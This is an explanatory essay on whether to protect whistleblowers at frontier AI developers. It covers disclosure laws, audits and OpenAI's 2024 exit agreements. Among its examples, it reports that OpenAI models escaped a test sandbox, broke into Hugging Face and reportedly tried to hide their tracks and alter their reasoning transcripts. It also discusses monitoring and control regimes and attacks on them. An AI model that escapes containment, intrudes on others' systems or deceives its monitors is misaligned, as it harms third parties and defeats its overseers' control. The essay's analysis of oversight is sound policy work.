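# Insider Knowledge as the Case for Protecting AI Whistleblowers

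## The argument from what outsiders cannot see

A whistleblower is a worker who passes on information about wrongdoing or danger at an employer, usually against the employer's wishes. Many countries protect whistleblowers with laws that forbid employers to punish them for certain disclosures and that may void contracts prohibiting such disclosures. Since 2024, some employees, lawyers and legislators have pressed for similar protection at frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

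The main argument for protecting AI whistleblowers is that more information about the dangers of frontier models would reach outsiders. Much of what determines whether a model is dangerous happens on the developer's own computers and in its own meetings, and people outside learn of it late, in summary or never. Economists use the term information asymmetry when one party, in this case the developer, knows facts that others need and cannot observe. Employees know some of those facts too, and supporters argue that more of them would come out if the law shielded employees. The strength of the argument depends on what outsiders actually miss and on whether a change in the law would change what employees do.

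### What happens inside, and what gets out

A training run is the process that produces a model. Engineers feed a large body of text, code and images through a neural network, often for months, while an algorithm adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that determine how the model turns an input into an output. Further rounds of training shape its behaviour, such as which requests it refuses. The staff who run this process see the data, the logs, the unfinished versions of the model and whatever goes wrong. Outsiders usually hear of a run when the company announces the result. Developers have commercial reasons for keeping quiet. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) lists early knowledge of a new run among the things a competitor would want. Companies also publish little about their data. *The California Report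 on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), a review that the state's governor requested, cites a 2024 index on which major developers scored 34% on average for openness about training data. The score is old, and both California and the European Union have passed laws requiring more disclosure of such data.

Internal evaluations are tests that a developer runs on its own model. Staff measure, for example, whether the model can help with a cyberattack, and a red team attacks the model to find ways around its safeguards. The testers see every attempt, including those that never reach a write-up. The public gets a system card, usually at release, in which the developer reports on the model's abilities, tests and safeguards. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, object that public information rarely gives the precise conditions of a test or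 shows whether the company softened or withheld a bad result.

Some outsiders do get more access. Charnock and colleagues report that the UK's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested non-public versions of safeguards at Anthropic and OpenAI and found weaknesses, and that the companies used these findings to strengthen the safeguards. But such external evaluation, in which a body outside the company tests a model's behaviour or abilities, depends on the company's cooperation. Brundage and colleagues note that developers can substantially influence its timing, its scope and what the evaluators publish.

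Internal deployment is a developer's use of a model in its own work, before or without public release. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025, updated 2026) lists Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 as models that the companies appear to have used this way before release. An internal model can differ from the product later released under its name. In *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, Kwon and Casper (2026) describe "helpful-only" versions that comply with any request, and systems with permission to run code on company servers or start training runs. Only the staff who work with such a model or monitor it see what it does. When a product is released, users complain about it and researchers probe it, which produces evidence the company cannot suppress. Kwon and Casper point out that an internal model produces no such evidence, so outsiders learn only what the company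 chooses to disclose.

Companies sometimes choose to let outsiders see what happens internally. Anthropic said it had used its Mythos model widely in-house during the later stages of development. It also let David Rein, of the evaluation organisation METR, spend three weeks attacking part of its system for monitoring internal agents, and he found several new vulnerabilities. Charnock and colleagues, who report both facts, want developers to disclose a good deal more, including roughly how many employees have access to internal models and how senior they are. Without such figures, outsiders cannot estimate how many employees might witness anything an internal model does.

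A safety decision is a choice by management about testing, safeguards, release or the response to an incident, such as whether to postpone a launch after a worrying test. Fewer people see this decision being made than see the test itself. A researcher may know the result but not why the executives discounted it. Outsiders see the release and the company's stated reasons. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found no established mechanism for validating a developer's decision to accept risk before release. Access to the model would not fill the gap, because even months of testing would not show who inside the company had warned whom about it. *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof* (2026), a study of what litigants against AI companies lack, lists seven kinds of thing that the developer holds and the other side needs, and it lists the model separately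 from documentation of design decisions and organisational knowledge.

### The argument in steps

Written out, the case for protection has five premises:

1. Facts that bear on public safety arise inside frontier developers.
2. Channels other than employees' disclosures miss some of these facts.
3. Some employees know the facts that those channels miss.
4. Contracts and fear of dismissal keep some of these employees silent.
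5. Legal protection would lead more of them to speak.

It follows that protection would bring out facts about public safety that would otherwise stay hidden.

The best-known statement of this argument is *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, an open letter of June 2024 from thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The signatories wrote that AI companies hold substantial non-public information about their systems' limits and the adequacy of their safeguards, and have only weak duties to share it. They added that employees are "among the few people" who can hold the companies to account so long as effective government oversight is missing.

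Bullock and Arnold (2025) make the case with a hypothetical in *Protecting AI Whistleblowers*, written for the Institute for Law & AI. A company trains a model that outperforms its rivals. A routine internal test then shows that the model will plan and carry out devastating cyberattacks if someone makes some effort to get around its safeguards. Under pressure to release, the company adds protections that its own staff think are easy to circumvent, and misrepresents the test results in public. An employee who knows this could tell the government. But it is unclear whether the company has broken any law, and Bullock and Arnold, writing in mid-2025, doubted that such an employee would have any legal recourse after being fired. An employee aware of that might say nothing.

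Employees in this industry have an unusual amount to lose. Ganz and Koch (2026), in *AI Whistleblowing Law*, a guide from the non-profit AI Whistleblower Initiative, cite self-reported median pay of about $557,000 a year for engineers at Anthropic, with 44–57% of it in equity. Many staff are also not US citizens and can lose their visas if they are dismissed. Contracts add to the pressure to stay silent, even where a court might refuse to enforce them, because the threat of a lawsuit deters people whether or not the suit would succeed, as Bullock and Arnold observe.

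The first two premises are hard to dispute, given how little information leaves a developer without its consent. The claim that employees know what other channels miss needs qualifying. Kwon and Casper write that whistleblowing works only if insiders recognise a problem, understand why a regulator would care about it, and accept the risk to their careers despite legal protection. An engineer who sees only one component of a system may do none of these. A company can also restrict information it wants to keep quiet to a small group, so fewer employees may know the most sensitive facts.

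The last premise, that protection would lead more employees to speak, has the weakest evidence. Beri and Baker (2026), in *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, drew thirty cases at random from public lists of notable whistleblowers, covering fifteen industries from 1978 to 2020. Employers or others retaliated in 57–67% of them (the range allows for cases with missing information), and fear of retaliation was a discouraging factor in over 40%. Beri and Baker infer that protection could make people significantly more likely to report. That is plausible, but everyone in the sample reported anyway, and Beri and Baker acknowledge that they have no proper comparison group of people who saw wrongdoing and kept quiet. They recorded what they could about silent colleagues but found it too sparse and imprecise to release as data. The study therefore shows that the fear is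 real and often justified, but not how many people stay silent because of it or how many of those would speak if a statute protected them.

Insiders may stay silent because they expect no one to act on their reports, rather than because they fear retaliation. Many of the whistleblowers in Beri and Baker's sample had this doubt, and Ganz and Koch call the expectation of inaction the primary deterrent to whistleblowing. A ban on retaliation does not address that expectation. If Ganz and Koch are right, protection without a competent body to receive reports may change behaviour less than its advocates hope.

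### Only source, main source, additional source

Advocates tend not to distinguish between three claims about employees: that they are the only source of safety-relevant facts, the main source, or a useful additional one. Bullock and Arnold write that the people who helped create a model will often be "the only people" with the information and expertise to identify its risks. A few paragraphs later, they expect whistleblowers to be "a key source" however good the government's other means of gathering information become. Ben Gantt, a Harvard law student who makes the same case, credits employees with "unique visibility". In the California review, Bommasani and colleagues make a much more modest claim. They write that most of what outsiders learn about developers' practices comes from the developers' deliberate disclosures, and that employees supply information under exceptional circumstances.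 They still recommend protecting whistleblowers, alongside third-party evaluation and public reporting.

The claim that employees are the only source is ambiguous. Employees may well be the only people who know a fact, but that does not make an insider disclosure (information that a current or former employee or contractor passes on without the company's approval) the only way for the fact to get out. An auditor can interview the same employee, or a law can require the company to write down what the employee knows and send it to an authority. To show that disclosure is the only route for a given kind of fact, one would have to show that no other route exists or could exist. A single fact of that kind that emerged by another route would refute the claim.

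A narrow version of the argument can survive that test. Kwon and Casper examine a bill in the US Congress that would require developers of advanced AI to take part in government evaluations but ties enforcement to external release. A company could run a powerful system only in-house for years, in breach of the bill, and in their reading nobody would detect it unless a whistleblower spoke up or the company eventually released the system. This claim covers only one kind of fact under one proposed law, and a duty to register would weaken it.

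Showing that employees are the main source would require counting how many of the important facts that came out did so through each channel. Such a count would suffer from selection bias, because a tally of scandals favours whichever sources talk to reporters, and nobody can list the facts that never emerged. Beri and Baker's finding that at least 90% of their whistleblowers were insiders does not help answer this, because they sampled from lists of whistleblowers. Their figure describes who whistleblowers are, not what share of wrongdoing they uncover.

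The claim that employees are a useful additional source of information needs far less evidence. A few well-documented disclosures would be enough, provided each revealed something new and true that would not have come out in time through another channel. Judging that requires estimating what would have happened without the disclosure, so a single case rarely settles the claim beyond dispute.

### What protection adds

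Simple arithmetic shows how much of this the case for protection depends on. Take one safety-relevant fact inside a developer. Let a be the chance that some channel other than an insider disclosure reveals it, such as the company's publications, an audit, a report to a regulator, an outside researcher or a victim. If none of those channels reveals it, let w0 be the chance that an employee does so without protection, and w1 the chance with protection.

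Without protection, the fact comes out with probability a + (1 − a) × w0. With protection, the probability is a + (1 − a) × w1. The difference is what protection gains:

gain = (1 − a) × (w1 − w0)

Suppose, for illustration, that a = 0.5, w0 = 0.20 and w1 = 0.35. Then the gain is 0.5 × 0.15 = 0.075. Out of 1,000 such facts, 500 come out through other channels whether or not employees are protected. Employees reveal 100 of the remaining 500 without protection and 175 with it, so the total rises from 600 to 675.

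The gain is zero if either factor is zero. This happens if other channels reveal everything (a = 1), so employees have nothing to add, or if protection leaves their behaviour unchanged (w1 = w0). Behaviour could stay the same because the people willing to speak already do, or because the others stay silent for reasons that a statute does not remove.

The case for protection depends on how much the law changes what employees do, not on whether they are the only source or even the main one. In the invented example, employees bring out 100 facts before protection and everything else brings out 500, yet the law still adds 75. If instead a = 0, employees are the only source, but the law adds nothing if they reveal nine facts in ten with or without protection. Beri and Baker's sample cannot measure the change in what employees do.

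Better audits and reporting laws shrink the gain from protection. If they raised a from 0.5 to 0.7 in the example, 760 facts in 1,000 would come out without protection, more than protection alone achieves, and adding protection would bring out a further 45 instead of 75. But the formula treats a as fixed, and protection might raise it. Brundage and colleagues want auditors' access to include staff interviews, and an employee who fears for her job will presumably tell an auditor less. In that case the formula understates the gain. On the other hand, w0 and w1 apply only to facts that every other channel has missed. If those are mostly facts that management guards closely, few employees will know them, and w0 and w1 may both be low.

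The formula also counts a trivial fact the same as a grave one. It leaves out false alarms and the risk that trade secrets will be disclosed along with a warning. Bullock and Arnold concede that too broad a law could let disgruntled staff hand technical secrets to competitors.

### Five questions for a disclosure

Nobody can observe a, w0 or w1 directly for a frontier developer. Actual disclosures offer indirect evidence about them, and the same five questions apply to each:

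- **What was new?** A statement that repeats what a system card already contained adds nothing to public knowledge, however dramatic the resignation that came with it.
- **Who revealed it?** The source may be a current or former employee, the company, an outside researcher, a court or an authority. If the company or a victim got there first, the case shows another channel at work.
- **What confirmed it?** Documents, a second witness or an admission by the company all count for more than one person's account.
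- **Would an audit or a mandated report have carried it, and when?** An audit is an independent check of a company's practices and claims against a standard, using its records, staff and systems. A mandated report is a document or incident notice that the law requires a developer to publish or send to an authority. Timing matters here, because a fact that reaches a regulator three months after a release cannot affect the decision to release.
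- **What changed as a result?** The company may have altered a policy, or a legislature may have acted, or nothing may have happened. Ganz and Koch regard an agency with the power to act as equally important as protection itself.

The answers are better evidence of whether employees add anything to the other channels than of whether protection would make more of them speak. The best clue to the second question is usually the position of the person who spoke. If they waited until they had resigned, or until the company had released them from a contract, that is some sign that the job or the contract had been holding them back. Speaking openly while still employed and unprotected is evidence that w0 was already above zero.

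## What audits and mandated reports can show

The case for protecting whistleblowers weakens as other channels improve. The chance that a safety-relevant fact comes out without an insider (*a* above) used to depend mostly on what frontier developers chose to publish. Since January 2026, California has required them to publish some facts and report others to the state. European regulators have gained enforcement powers, and some outside assessors have obtained or been promised access to the companies' models and records.

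It is too early to judge most audit and reporting rules by their results, and no American state requires an audit before 2028. No comparable rules applied in 2023 or 2024, so for an insider disclosure made in those years, one can only ask whether the present rules would have revealed the same fact.

### What California requires

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (California Legislature, *Senate Bill No. 53*, 2025), usually called SB 53, is the model for the other state laws. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and places heavier duties on "large" developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million.

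A large developer must publish a safety framework, a document explaining how it tests its models for catastrophic risk and what it does about the results. The law lists ten topics the framework must cover, including security, incident response, and the review before a release or extensive in-house use. The law sets no thresholds or safeguards of its own, so the company decides what to promise. The company must follow its framework but may rewrite it, as long as it publishes any material change with a justification within 30 days.

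"Catastrophic" here refers narrowly to a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve the model helping with weapons of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime unsupervised, or escaping control. The definition excludes harm that a chatbot does to users one at a time, however many it harms.

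When a large developer releases a model, it must publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments and their results, and state the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. It can do this in a system card. The company may redact trade secrets and anything that would endanger security, but it must describe and justify the redactions and keep the full text for five years. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. That ban applies whether or not the company has released the model. The duty to publish a report applies only on release, which the law defines as making the model available to a third party, so a model that the company only uses itself requires no release report.

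California relies on a confidential filing for such models. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it specifies, a large developer sends the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use. The law exempts these summaries from public-records requests. The developer must describe in its framework how it assesses risk from internal use, but it decides how deep the assessment goes and which findings reach the summary. The statute does not define internal use, so it is unclear whether a mishap during training would belong in the filing.

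The Office of Emergency Services also receives reports of "critical safety incidents". A developer must report an incident within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Members of the public can also report incidents, using the online portal described on Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page. The office must review developers' reports but can choose whether to review those from the public.

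The effect of these deadlines depends on what counts as an incident. Tampering with a model's weights, stealing them, or losing control of a model counts only if it leads to death or bodily injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk also counts. Without such harm, a developer has to report only if a model deceives it to subvert its controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to elicit it is exempt.

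SB 53 had an early test in July 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and software. According to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report this, because the law covers only incidents that kill, injure or cause catastrophic harm, and expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running.

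That account leaves out the clause on deception and makes the exclusion too broad. The statute exempts tests designed to elicit deception of the developer, but OpenAI was measuring its models' ability to hack. According to Sam Manning of the think tank GovAI, the agents had tried to cover their tracks and alter the transcripts of their reasoning (Gioino, 2026, *We can't trust them completely*). If he is right, a lawyer could argue that OpenAI had a duty to report. KQED's conclusion may still be correct, because the deception must also demonstrate a material increase in catastrophic risk. But the developer is the first to decide whether it does, and if the developer decides it doesn't, the state may never hear of the incident. Some officials did hear of this one, since OpenAI told Bloomberg that it had been in contact with law enforcement and other authorities.

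OpenAI, which had lobbied against SB 53 a year earlier, asked California for a stricter law in August 2026. It proposed requiring developers to monitor new models during training and evaluation for serious incidents, such as breaking into computer systems, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*. Darren Kimura, who runs a company selling AI control systems, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the proposal might protect OpenAI from smaller rivals who cannot afford the monitoring, but that such protections might still be needed. The proposal addresses a gap in reporting, since developers cannot report incidents they have not noticed.

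The public will learn little from the notices. The Office of Emergency Services is to publish anonymised, aggregated information once a year, and the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code* gives 1 January 2027 as the date for the first report. A reader might learn that several incidents had occurred, but not at which company. Only the attorney general can sue for penalties, which are capped at $1 million per violation. That is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company at the $500 million threshold, and a smaller share for larger companies.

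*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace report, defends the basic design. It argues that because companies hold most of the technical expertise, the state should let them devise their own practices, make them disclose the evidence and then check it. It adds that California still needs to strengthen its evaluation system and ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. SB 53 provides few ways to check the evidence companies disclose, and neither it nor New York's law requires an independent audit (Cooley, *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation*, 2026).

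### New York and the European Union

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version in March 2026, and the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes that it is closer to California's law than an earlier version was. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has the same thresholds as California's law and requires the same release reports.

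New York's law differs from California's mainly in its shorter reporting deadline. A developer must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of determining that one has occurred, or of learning facts that would support a reasonable belief that one has, so it cannot delay the notice by putting off its own determination. It needs the agreement of a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services to file its internal-use summaries less often than every three months. That office can also issue rules. Repeat violations can cost $3 million each. But New York adopted California's definition of a critical safety incident, so the shorter deadline applies to the same narrow class of events.

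The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold, poses "systemic risk". The provider must evaluate the model, reduce the risks and report serious incidents without undue delay to the AI Office, part of the European Commission. These duties have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate models itself with access that extends to source code, and fine a company up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

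A code of practice spells out the duties in detail, and companies can sign it voluntarily to show that they comply with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed in 2025, xAI accepted only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. Under the code, a company gives the AI Office a report on each model by the time of release, or up to 15 working days later if it supplies an interim version. The report must explain why the company judges the remaining risks acceptable and how it decided to go ahead. California's release report has no equivalent requirement. The regulator can learn more about management's reasoning from the report to the AI Office than from any other document that a developer must produce, but the company writes it for the regulator and may well omit, for example, that two senior engineers objected.

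The code's deadlines for reporting incidents depend on the harm: two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm. A cyberattack by a model can therefore be reportable even if nobody is hurt. Most of this information stays with the AI Office. Companies are expected to publish summaries only where needed to assess or reduce systemic risk.

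The Act is weakest before a model reaches the market, because it exempts research, testing and development during that period. Lawyers can argue either way about whether it covers a model that a developer uses only in-house.

### Checking a promise against published documents

In February 2026 the Midas Project, an AI watchdog group, used OpenAI's own safety framework and its own account of following it to accuse the company of breaking California's new AI safety law. It did so even though outsiders seem to have little to check when a company writes both documents. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, set out both sides.

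OpenAI had just released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, said it was the first to reach the "high" category for cybersecurity risk in OpenAI's framework. The framework called for models in that category to have special safeguards against deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding their abilities. The Midas Project found no sign that OpenAI had put these safeguards in place before release. The group argued that OpenAI had therefore violated SB 53, which requires developers to follow their own frameworks.

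OpenAI replied that the Midas Project had misread the framework. It said the safeguards were necessary only if high cyber risk occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over extended periods, and that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked that ability. It conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the intent in the model's safety report. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, read the same documents and did not find them ambiguous. The Midas Project added that OpenAI should have clarified the rule before the release.

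Both sides agreed that OpenAI had put the model in the high category, and OpenAI argued that the safeguards were unnecessary, not that it had applied them. The Midas Project established this much without inside help. The remaining disputes were about the meaning of a text, which anyone can debate, and about the model's autonomy, which outsiders could not settle. OpenAI based its view of this autonomy on proxy tests and the judgement of internal experts, including its Safety Advisory Group, and acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy. The Midas Project could reply only that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model already led public benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously.

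Published documents also do not show when OpenAI adopted its reading of the framework. If staff had always understood the rule to require both conditions, the company merely drafted it badly. It would be much more serious if someone proposed the reading after the test results came in, to avoid delaying the release. Emails or minutes would probably settle the question, and an employee who attended the discussion might too. California's attorney general can sue, but his office would not tell Nolan whether it was investigating.

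Drew reported a similar, earlier case in *XAI Broke Its Safety Policy With Coding Model*. According to company documents, xAI published a safety policy in August 2025 and almost immediately violated it by releasing Grok Code Fast 1. SB 53 was not yet in force, so the violation carried no penalty under that law.

Checking a company's published documents works when a breach is visible in them. A company that falsely claims to have applied a safeguard publishes the same documents as one that applied it. SB 53 forbids the false claim, but someone with inside access still has to discover that it is false.

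### Testing the model and examining the company

People often use "audit" for any outside assessment, though assessors can have very different kinds of access. In the most common arrangement, called black-box access, an evaluator sends the model thousands of requests, such as requests for help with a cyberattack, and records the answers. This produces evidence that does not depend on the developer's own tests, but only about the version supplied and the requests tried. If that version has its safeguards on, the results may reveal little about the version that staff use without them.

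White-box access lets an evaluator inspect and alter a model's internals, including its weights. The evaluator can examine the calculations behind an answer, or test whether further training easily brings out an ability the model appears to lack. This makes it harder for a developer, or a model, to conceal a dangerous ability. But it provides facts only about the model, and doesn't reveal, for example, what the chief executive said after reading the test results.

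To learn about a company's conduct, an assessor has to read its records and question its staff. Suppose a company reports in a system card that its model failed a test of hacking ability. An evaluator who queries the model may confirm the result, and one who inspects its internals may find that the ability is present but suppressed. Only someone with the test logs can find that the model passed on three earlier attempts and that the company reported just the fourth, and the person who ran the test may be able to explain why.

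In their January 2026 work on frontier AI auditing, Brundage and colleagues want this deeper access to become normal. They propose four "AI Assurance Levels", ranging from an audit of a particular system over a limited period to continuous verification that should hold up even if the company tries to deceive the auditor. An auditor who assumes the company's files are complete will miss whatever the company leaves out.

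Complete files can also be hard to use. AI agents produce far more text than people can read, so investigators use other AI systems to sift it. Alan Chan, also of GovAI, called the tools investigators used on the agents' records after the Hugging Face attack "super, super unreliable", according to Gioino. He also said that the evaluations developers publish before releasing a model may not reflect how they use the model themselves, since models inside the companies sometimes run without key safeguards.

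Governments have mostly sought access to models. Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026) reports that an American executive order of June 2026 asks for access to advanced models for a month before release, down from the 90 days proposed in an earlier draft. A month of testing may show officials what a model can do before the public can use it.

### Audits by law and by promise

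Illinois became the first state to require independent audits of frontier developers when its governor signed SB 315 in July 2026, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the bill's formal name, a large developer must hire an outside auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies as large, whichever is later.

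The company must give the auditor access to all materials "reasonably necessary" for the work, including unredacted versions of everything it publishes under the act. It may require the auditor to read them on its premises and forbid copying or note-taking. The company also chooses and pays the auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result, but an auditor who hopes to be hired again next year still has a reason to be lenient.

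The auditor checks whether the company has complied with the section of the act that covers frameworks, release reports, internal-use summaries and honest statements. The auditor must describe any material deviation and the company's rationale for it, and must assess internal controls, including whether the senior staff in charge have real authority. In a dispute like the one over GPT-5.3-Codex, an auditor could read the discussions that the Midas Project could not.

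An audit could still miss important facts. The duty to report incidents is in another section of the act, so the auditor would consider an unreported incident only as far as it bears on the framework, which must cover the response to incidents. The act mentions materials but not interviews, although an auditor could presumably ask for them. The auditor also measures the company against its own promises, so a company with a weak framework can follow it faithfully, pass the audit and still release a dangerous model.

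Within 30 days of receiving the auditor's report, the company must publish a summary of the findings and a redacted copy, which also goes to the state. If officials ask for the report, the act gives them access "with redactions", so the company and its auditor may be the only ones who ever read all of it.

A voluntary arrangement came sooner, on 29 September 2026, when President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, each company is to monitor its models during training and deployment, including for unintended access to other computer systems. An internal team checks that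 the monitoring works, and an external auditor or evaluator also assesses it. Both report to an independent committee of the company's board, which must ensure that problems are fixed.

The accord covers training, which SB 53 largely leaves out. If the companies carry it out, directors will hear about incidents they might otherwise miss, but outsiders may hear nothing because the auditor's findings go to the board. The accord does not appoint a common auditor or set a single testing method. The companies are to meet regularly to work out standards.

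Embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work within the company with access close to an employee's, would come closer still to the daily work. In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, committed his company to admitting them, and Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. An embedded evaluator might learn of a failed test the same day and could ask the engineer about it informally.

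The companies had already granted narrower access. Anthropic had let one METR researcher spend three weeks attacking part of its monitoring system, and METR had investigated the Hugging Face attack afterward. Neither arrangement gave METR a permanent place inside a developer, and the pledges leave the company in control of the terms. An evaluator who sees everything but may publish only what the company approves adds little to public knowledge. Evaluators also need employees to feel free to talk to them, and a dispute over staff contact with evaluators accompanied OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in October.

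### How far each channel reaches

An example shows the differences in timing. Suppose a model in training breaks into another company's server on 1 March 2028. Nobody is hurt, and the model has not deceived its developer. California, New York and Illinois would not require an incident notice. A confidential summary might mention the break-in by the end of May, if the developer regards training as internal use and includes the event in its assessment. The developer could also describe it in the release report in September, but has no clear duty to do so. An Illinois auditor might find it in the logs, and the public would then be able to read a redacted account within 30 days of the company receiving the audit report. Under the European code, the AI Office could hear within five days, if the Act applies to a model still in training. An engineer who saw an alert about the break-in could call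 a reporter the same day.

The table shows which facts each channel can reveal. "By design" means a rule or the assessor's access should reveal the fact even if the company would rather keep it quiet. "If candid" means the fact comes out only if the company chooses to record or mention it. The columns for audits and embedded evaluators show what the assessor could learn, much of which may not be shared beyond the company's board.

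| Fact | Published frameworks and release reports | Notices and confidential filings to authorities | Outside tests of the model | Audit of records and staff | Embedded evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training incidents | If candid | By design for the gravest harms and some deception; otherwise if candid | Not reached | By design if logged and relevant to the framework | By design while present |
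| Test results | By design, in summary | By design in the EU model report | By design, for the version supplied | By design, including the original logs | By design |
| Internal use | Policy by design; actual use if candid | By design, in a summary that the company writes | If candid about which versions staff use | By design | By design |
| Management's reasons | If candid | Official reasons by design in the EU; otherwise if candid | Not reached | By design if written down; otherwise if candid | If candid, depending on which meetings are open |
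| Broken promises | By design if the breach shows in the documents; otherwise if candid | If candid | By design only for promises about the model's behaviour | By design | By design for work the evaluator can observe |

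## OpenAI's exit agreements and the Right to Warn letter, 2024

Until May 2024, an OpenAI engineer who told a reporter about a safety problem could lose most of what she owned, even if she had already left the company.

On 17 May 2024, the news site Vox first reported that OpenAI's exit agreement forbade departing employees to criticise the company for the rest of their lives. Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's team on controlling future AI systems, had resigned that week. Leike's first public explanation was "I resigned", though he criticised the company's attitude to safety a few days later. Outsiders wondered why former staff said so little, and Piper (2024), who had seen the agreement, offered it as a reason in *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can’t*.

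Technology companies routinely use non-disclosure agreements, which forbid people to reveal confidential information. A non-disparagement agreement also forbids criticism, even criticism based on public facts. OpenAI's exit agreement contained both, and it barred former employees from acknowledging that it existed. Anyone who refused to sign, or who signed and later broke the agreement, could lose all their vested equity, the part of their stake in the company that they had already earned.

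### How the equity clause worked

The threat was based on a contract that staff had accepted long before they left. OpenAI's *Amended and Restated Limited Liability Company Agreement of Aestas, LLC* (2023) sets the terms for the holding company through which employees own their equity units. A quarter of a grant vested after one year and the rest in equal monthly instalments over the next three. Someone who left after three years had earned three quarters of the grant and lost the rest, which is normal for a start-up.

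The abnormal terms applied to the three quarters already earned. Within 60 days of leaving, the person had to sign a "general release" of claims, giving up the right to sue the company over anything that had happened up to then. Otherwise the company would cancel every unit, backdated to the day of departure, and the person would have to return any payments received on those units since then.

This clause requires a release in a form "acceptable to the Company" but does not mention criticism. It names three rights that the release may not reduce, none of which concerns speech. OpenAI could therefore add the ban on criticism to the exit papers containing the release, and departing employees had to accept both to keep their equity. Current employees who read the equity agreement would have had little reason to suspect this. According to *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a post published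 soon after Piper's article, OpenAI had silenced hundreds of former employees without many of its current staff realising.

On 22 May Vox followed up with a report on hundreds of pages of leaked documents. The equity agreement allowed 60 days to sign, but in two cases the exit papers expired after seven. When one employee asked for two more weeks to review them, a company representative replied that not signing "could impact your equity". Most people signed, and in return they only kept equity they had already earned. A California employment lawyer told Vox that threatening to take it back was "egregious and unusual".

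One former employee declined to sign and hired a lawyer. OpenAI then stopped threatening to cancel his units and instead told him he would be unable to sell them. Because OpenAI is a private company, staff can generally sell only in "tender offers", sales the company arranges, and the Aestas agreement let the company choose who took part. Equity that its owner cannot sell is worth little while the company stays private. OpenAI could have shut him out of every sale and still truthfully said it had never taken back anyone's vested equity.

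Dropping the 60-day clause alone would not have made a critic's equity safe, because the agreement also let OpenAI cancel a former employee's units after removing them as a member. It could remove them if it decided in good faith that keeping them would be materially adverse to its interests.

### Kokotajlo's refusal and OpenAI's retreat

Daniel Kokotajlo joined OpenAI in 2022 to work on governance and forecast AI progress. He quit in April 2024, telling colleagues he had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly, and refused to sign the exit papers. In a New York Times report carried by the NZ Herald, he valued his vested equity at about $1.7 million, the vast majority of his net worth. TIME reported about $2 million.

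It is less clear what he lost in the end. Piper wrote that he had to surrender the equity, while the New York Times said that he "was prepared to forfeit" it. OpenAI later promised not to cancel anyone's vested equity, and if it kept that promise, he still has his units, but he had no such promise when he refused. He wrote online that, despite refusing, he was still bound by confidentiality obligations from when he joined, so he could criticise OpenAI but not freely reveal what he had seen there.

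OpenAI first responded after Piper's article appeared, when a spokesperson told her that the company had never cancelled vested equity and would not do so if people declined to sign. People close to the company said this was a change of policy as they understood it. When Piper asked whether the policy had changed, the spokesperson answered, "This statement reflects reality."

The next day Sam Altman, the chief executive, conceded that the exit documents had contained a provision about cancelling equity. He apologised and said he had not known about it. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told staff that the provision dated from 2019 and that his team had noticed it about a month earlier. But the leaked papers included the Aestas agreement, which Altman signed in April 2023, and a letter Kwon signed that plainly stated the 60-day condition.

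Gizmodo thought the documents suggested that Altman did know. His signature proves he approved the agreement, though he may never have read the clause, which is on page 51. Kwon's position is harder to defend, because he signed a letter to departing staff that contained the condition.

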